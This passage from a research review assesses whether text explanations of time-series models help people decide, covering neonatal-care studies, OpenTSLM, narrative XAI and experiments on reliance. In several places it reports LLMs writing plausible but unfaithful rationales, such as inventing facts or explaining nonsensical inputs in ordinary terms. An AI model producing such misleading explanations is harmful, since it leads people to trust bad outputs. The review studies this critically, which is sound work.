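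The results also show that fluent reasoning can make a forecast worse. When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned before forecasting, its error fell by about 20% on solar power but rose by more than half on Amazon's share price. The researchers call this "narrative bias": the model invents a causal story and then bases its forecast on it.

LLM verifiers can catch crude mistakes. When researchers inserted fabricated events or swapped the subject matter in 50 references, the verifier's average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34, and it rejected 94% of the altered references. It is less clear whether such verifiers catch a plausible cause that doesn't apply. For example, a published sample explanation for pasta sales at a grocery store in Italy raises the forecast before the American holidays Memorial Day and Independence Day, and predicts panic buying before a tornado outbreak that struck the United States in May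 2015.

All of these events are real, so a web search would confirm them. The forecast may still have beaten the baseline, because the explanation also describes a strong weekly cycle that could account for most of the forecast's accuracy. A model that correctly ignored the American events would match this reference less closely.

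## Do the explanations help people?

Someone who reads an explanation may like it, understand the model better, rely on the model more sensibly or make better decisions. These outcomes don't always occur together, and each needs its own kind of study.

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | People rate it, for example as clear, convincing or helpful. |
| Understanding the model | People predict the model's output, or how it would change if an input changed. |
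| Relying on the model only when it is right | People decide before and after seeing the model's prediction, and some of the predictions are wrong. |
| Deciding better | People decide with or without the explanation, and researchers compare their decisions with the right answer or the eventual cost. |

### Text and graphs in neonatal intensive care

Some of the most careful experiments on how text about time series affects decisions took place in neonatal intensive care, where monitors continuously record each baby's heart rate, oxygen levels, temperature and blood pressure. The texts summarised these data, and there was no predictive model to explain. The results therefore show whether text can help people use a time series, but not whether it helps them use a model's output.

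In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) tested 40 doctors and nurses. Each participant saw half of the scenarios as graphs and half as summaries written by two experts, and chose suitable actions from a list of 18. They chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text, and were just as fast. But most of them said they preferred the graphs, so judging the formats by preference alone would have favoured the less effective one.

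Experts don't have time to write such summaries on a working ward. The BabyTalk project therefore developed BT-45, a program that summarises about 45 minutes of data. It removes artefacts, such as a reading that drops to zero because a probe has fallen off, then identifies trends, works out how events are related and writes the text.

van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, compared BT-45's summaries with graphs and with text by clinicians. The participants were 35 doctors and nurses from the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Each worked through 24 scenarios, eight in each format, with up to three minutes for each. Different participants saw the same scenario in different formats, and nobody told them that a computer had written some of the texts.

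The score for a scenario was the proportion of appropriate actions the participant chose minus the proportion of inappropriate ones. Someone who chose one of the two appropriate actions and two of the 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

| Staff | Graphs | Human-written text | Computer-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
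| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Human-written text did significantly better than either alternative. The gain over graphs was modest. If every scenario had two appropriate actions, a gain of 0.06 would mean one more correct choice in about eight scenarios. The differences between staff groups could be due to chance.

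The human-written texts may have had an unfair advantage, because the three clinicians who wrote them also decided which actions were appropriate. The clinicians avoided clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the texts for it, but they may still have emphasised details they would have acted on themselves.

BT-45's texts did about as well as the graphs. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that the texts were "at least as good", which is slightly too strong, since a study of 35 people could easily miss a small difference. The result is still encouraging for BT-45, because the staff used similar graphs every day and the texts were new to them.

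A later BabyTalk system, BT-Nurse, wrote summaries for nurses at the end of a shift. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* describes a two-month trial on the ward, in which nurses found the summaries understandable in 90% of cases, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. The setting was more realistic than in the earlier experiments, but ratings don't show whether the babies' care improved.

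### What ratings of model explanations can show

Most studies of text that explains a time-series model also rely on ratings. To evaluate TSXplain, the template-based system that explains anomalies, Munir and colleagues showed seven experts and six novices 20 time series, each with its explanation. Both groups judged whether each explanation was relevant, sufficient and correct, and the experts also judged whether it was meaningful and satisfactory. Participants could answer only "agree" or "disagree".

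Most answers were favourable, although the experts found the explanation insufficient in 20% of cases and the novices in 22.5%. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the text worked better than a plot alone. It also can't show whether the text was faithful, and neither can the ratings of SAGE and VisAnomReasoner, the two LLM-based anomaly detectors.

Expert raters can check more of what an explanation claims. *OpenTSLM (2025)* presents language models that answer questions about medical time series and write a rationale before each answer. Five cardiologists reviewed 84 rationales about electrocardiograms, with at least two reviewers for each. They assessed whether the rationale identified the relevant features, connected them properly to the answer and accounted for the patient's circumstances.

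The reviewers judged 92.9% of the interpretations to be correct or partly correct. The model did best at using the patient's context, with 85.1% positive assessments, compared with 65.5% for recognising patterns and 62.5% for clinical reasoning. Some reviewers were consistently more generous than others.

However, the same model answered only 46.25% of the questions correctly on the full test set. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes partly correct interpretations and comes from a small sample. But a rationale can also be mostly sound and still end in a wrong answer, and *OpenTSLM* acknowledges that writing a rationale doesn't ensure that the model picks the right label. This combination could be risky, since a doctor who finds the first few statements correct may accept the diagnosis too.

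The paper describes the rationales as a transparent window into the model's reasoning, but neither the review nor TSXplain's survey could test this. The study also didn't compare the cardiologists' diagnoses with and without the rationales, so it can't show whether the text would help or mislead them.

### Convincing stories

The best evidence that people like narrative explanations comes from data other than time series. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories about predictions such as whether a pupil would fail mathematics. In a survey, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Among 36 data scientists, the figure was 77.8%, and only 38.9% of them said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding.

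Convincing stories can contain obvious mistakes. In a published example, GPT-4 was asked for a plausible, fluent story about a rejected loan application. It wrote that the applicant lived in "their own house", but the table above the story listed the housing as rented. Five of the data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that went beyond the facts.

Another survey measured understanding more directly by having 68 people answer questions about a credit-scoring model. They used a story for some applicants and a plot of the SHAP values for others.

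| Question | Correct with a story | Correct with a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you give this applicant credit? (counted as correct if it matched the model's decision) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

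The largest difference is partly a result of the design, because GPT-4 was prompted to end each story with a summary, and people then had to recognise one. The second question tests understanding better because people had to predict how the model would behave. Stories helped there too, and the difference was statistically significant.

Answers to the last question show that the stories made people no more likely to agree with the model than the plots did. Agreement doesn't measure the quality of decisions, because the model could be wrong about an applicant.

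People's impressions of their own performance were unreliable. In the same survey, 72.1% favoured the stories for speed, but respondents took about 10.6% longer on average when they answered from a story. The difference wasn't significant, but it doesn't support their impression.

### Understanding a forecaster from examples

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, developed a method that uses a small set of examples, rather than text, to help people understand how a time-series forecaster behaves overall. It scores stretches of a series for features such as a strong trend, a sudden change or a value outside the normal range. It then chooses high-scoring stretches that differ from those already in the set, so that people don't see the same kind of event repeatedly.

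In interviews about a model that predicts heart rate, three intensive-care clinicians preferred these examples to random ones and to ones chosen by an existing method. In a separate study on share prices, participants who saw the examples showed a better understanding of the model's overall behaviour. An explanation of a single forecast can't easily provide that understanding, because it doesn't show how the model behaves in other conditions. Studies of text explanations should therefore compare them with well-chosen examples as well as with no explanation.

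A similar project at the University of Bergen hasn't yet tested people. In *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI in Industry*, Røkholt (2026) selected simplified charging curves to teach users how a system decides whether an electric car's charging session is abnormal. LLMs stood in for the users and classified sessions before and after seeing the examples. The type of curve and the order of the examples appeared to affect how much the LLMs improved, but Røkholt warns that a language model with fixed parameters is a limited substitute for a person who is learning.

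Participants in the human tests of simulatability, with control-room operators and with XForecast's explanations, did not have to make practical decisions, such as how much electricity to buy.

### Why explanations rarely improve decisions

Even when decisions do improve, the reason may be that people have simply become more trusting. Suppose an operator receives 100 warnings about machine faults, 80 of which are right, and has to accept or reject each one:

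| | Right warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| With explanation | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 of 100 |

The explanation raised the number of correct decisions by eight, but the operator now accepts nearly every wrong warning. Accepting every warning without reading anything would have produced 80 correct decisions.

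Researchers often ask whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, which they call complementary performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews experiments on decisions made with AI advice and finds that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the model's answer.

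Their clearest example is a maze. If a model predicts only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check the prediction. If the model also highlights the path, anyone can trace it to see whether it hits a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually doesn't allow this kind of check.

Their table covers 29 combinations of study and task. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing.

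This striking pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification, made when the studies' results were already available. A stricter test would classify the explanations before running the experiment.

Two of the tasks without complementary performance, predicting share prices and choosing treatment for sepsis, involve data that change over time. In the share-price study, by Biran and McKeown, written justifications helped people tell whether a prediction was accurate. This is compatible with the lack of complementary performance, because an explanation can improve people's decisions without making them better than the model's.

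If Fok and Weld are right, explanations of anomalies should be more useful than explanations of forecasts. An operator who reads that a cold-store sensor gave four identical readings in a row can look at the curve and then check the sensor. Someone reading a forecast of next week's electricity use can't verify it yet and can only check what it was based on, such as whether last week's reading was right or whether Monday is a holiday.

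Fok and Weld go further and argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, although they accept that it matters for finding faults in a model. This seems too strong for forecasts, because an explanation that names the wrong input will lead readers to check the wrong thing.

### How fluent text could lead people to trust a bad forecast

Take the city model again, with a faulty meter that recorded 60 GWh last week when the city really used 52. The model forecasts 58 GWh, but would have forecast 53.2 from the correct figure. An engineer who knows about the meter could read either of these explanations:

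- "The forecast is high because cold weather has increased heating."
- "Last week's reading of 60 GWh accounts for 6 of the 8 GWh above average."

The first explanation sounds more natural and may be true of the weather, but the model doesn't use the temperature. It gives the engineer a good reason to accept the forecast and no reason to suspect the meter. The second is duller but directs the engineer to the faulty reading. An unfaithful explanation can therefore do harm by leaving out a useful clue, even if everything it says about the world is correct.

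Research on other kinds of data supports parts of this argument. *Adjust for Trust (2025)* cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It also suggests that showing people supporting explanations when their trust is low might stop them from rejecting good advice.

Explanations can also increase trust without making a system seem more understandable. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do (2025)* tested charts, rules and written language as explanations of an optimisation system. All three formats significantly raised the total score on a trust questionnaire, but participants didn't consistently rate the system as more understandable or predictable. Written language had the weakest effect, raising scores on only one of the questionnaire's six parts.

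People who trust a system more aren't necessarily better at judging when to follow it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need? (2025)*, people made decisions with explanations from a chat assistant. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its advice when they had been wrong and the advice was right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. A trust rating can't separate these two effects, so a study of reliance has to record people's answers before they see the advice.

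### Evidence from energy forecasts

For time series, the most direct evidence of misplaced reliance comes from experiments by Lukassen and colleagues on a household's electricity forecasts, with LLMs in place of lay readers. Across five experiments and 2,730 judgements, the written explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. Poor writing is unlikely to account for the results, because the explanations came from the best practical combination of model, attributions and prompt in *From XAI to Stories*.

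In the first experiment, the LLMs estimated whether a forecast's error was below 5%, from 5% to 15%, from 15% to 30%, or higher. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Information in addition to the forecast and inputs | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| The model's past accuracy | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| Both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
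| Both, plus a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Most of the increase in confidence came from the numbers, and the further increase with the written explanation wasn't significant. Lukassen and colleagues tested explanations written for a different week and concluded that having a text to read raised confidence, whatever the text said.

The task may have been too hard for the LLMs, in which case even an excellent explanation might not have improved their accuracy. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always choosing that range would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the LLMs were with any combination of information.

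The most worrying result is that LLM readers were less likely to flag unreliable forecasts when they had an explanation. In this experiment, the researchers altered the inputs so that they no longer resembled the model's training data, then had LLMs explain the resulting forecasts. The LLMs that wrote the explanations had apparently rationalised the strange inputs, giving ordinary-sounding reasons for the forecasts.

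This experiment measures misplaced reliance, though not people's, and doesn't show that unfaithful explanations caused it. The explanations were based on exact SHAP values for the forecasting model, so they may have described its behaviour fairly accurately. A faithful explanation can still be reassuring if it doesn't mention that the model's input was nonsensical. To find out whether unfaithful explanations are worse, researchers would need to give people both kinds for the same bad forecasts.

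### Comparing intrinsic and post-hoc text

None of these studies compares text written by a forecasting model with post-hoc text about the same forecasts. Fok and Weld cite two studies that found no significant difference between people's decisions with inherently interpretable models and with post-hoc explanations. But an interpretable model that people can inspect is very different from an LLM that writes its own reasons. Comparing the ratings of existing systems wouldn't help either, because their raters saw different series and used different criteria.

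A fair trial would use one model for every condition, so that the forecasts were identical and only the text varied. TimeOmni-o1 would be suitable because it writes its reasoning before the forecast. Energy traders or grid operators could see each forecast in one of four forms:

- the forecast and its likely range, without text
- the same, with the model's own reasoning
- the same, with a post-hoc explanation based on attributions
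- the same, with a fluent explanation that cites a factor shown to have no effect on the forecast.

The texts should be similar in length and style, and participants shouldn't know the source of each text. As in the neonatal study, different people would see the same case in different forms. Before the trial, researchers would use intervention tests to measure how faithful each text was. Otherwise, if the model's own reasoning did better, nobody could tell whether it was more faithful or just better written.

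Each participant would make a practical decision, such as how much electricity to buy, then see the forecast and decide again. Researchers would calculate what each decision would have cost, based on actual electricity use. They would also count how often participants moved towards good forecasts and away from bad ones. At the end, participants would predict the model's output for new series, to test their understanding, and rate the explanations.

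The trial would need many bad forecasts, which makes it expensive. Suppose 30 operators each see 40 forecasts, ten in each form, and a fifth of the forecasts are bad. Each operator then sees only two bad forecasts in each form, which gives 60 judgements of bad forecasts per form. Even if those judgements were independent, a difference of 15 percentage points in how often people accepted bad forecasts could easily be due to chance. Researchers could include more bad forecasts than operators normally see, but participants might notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.
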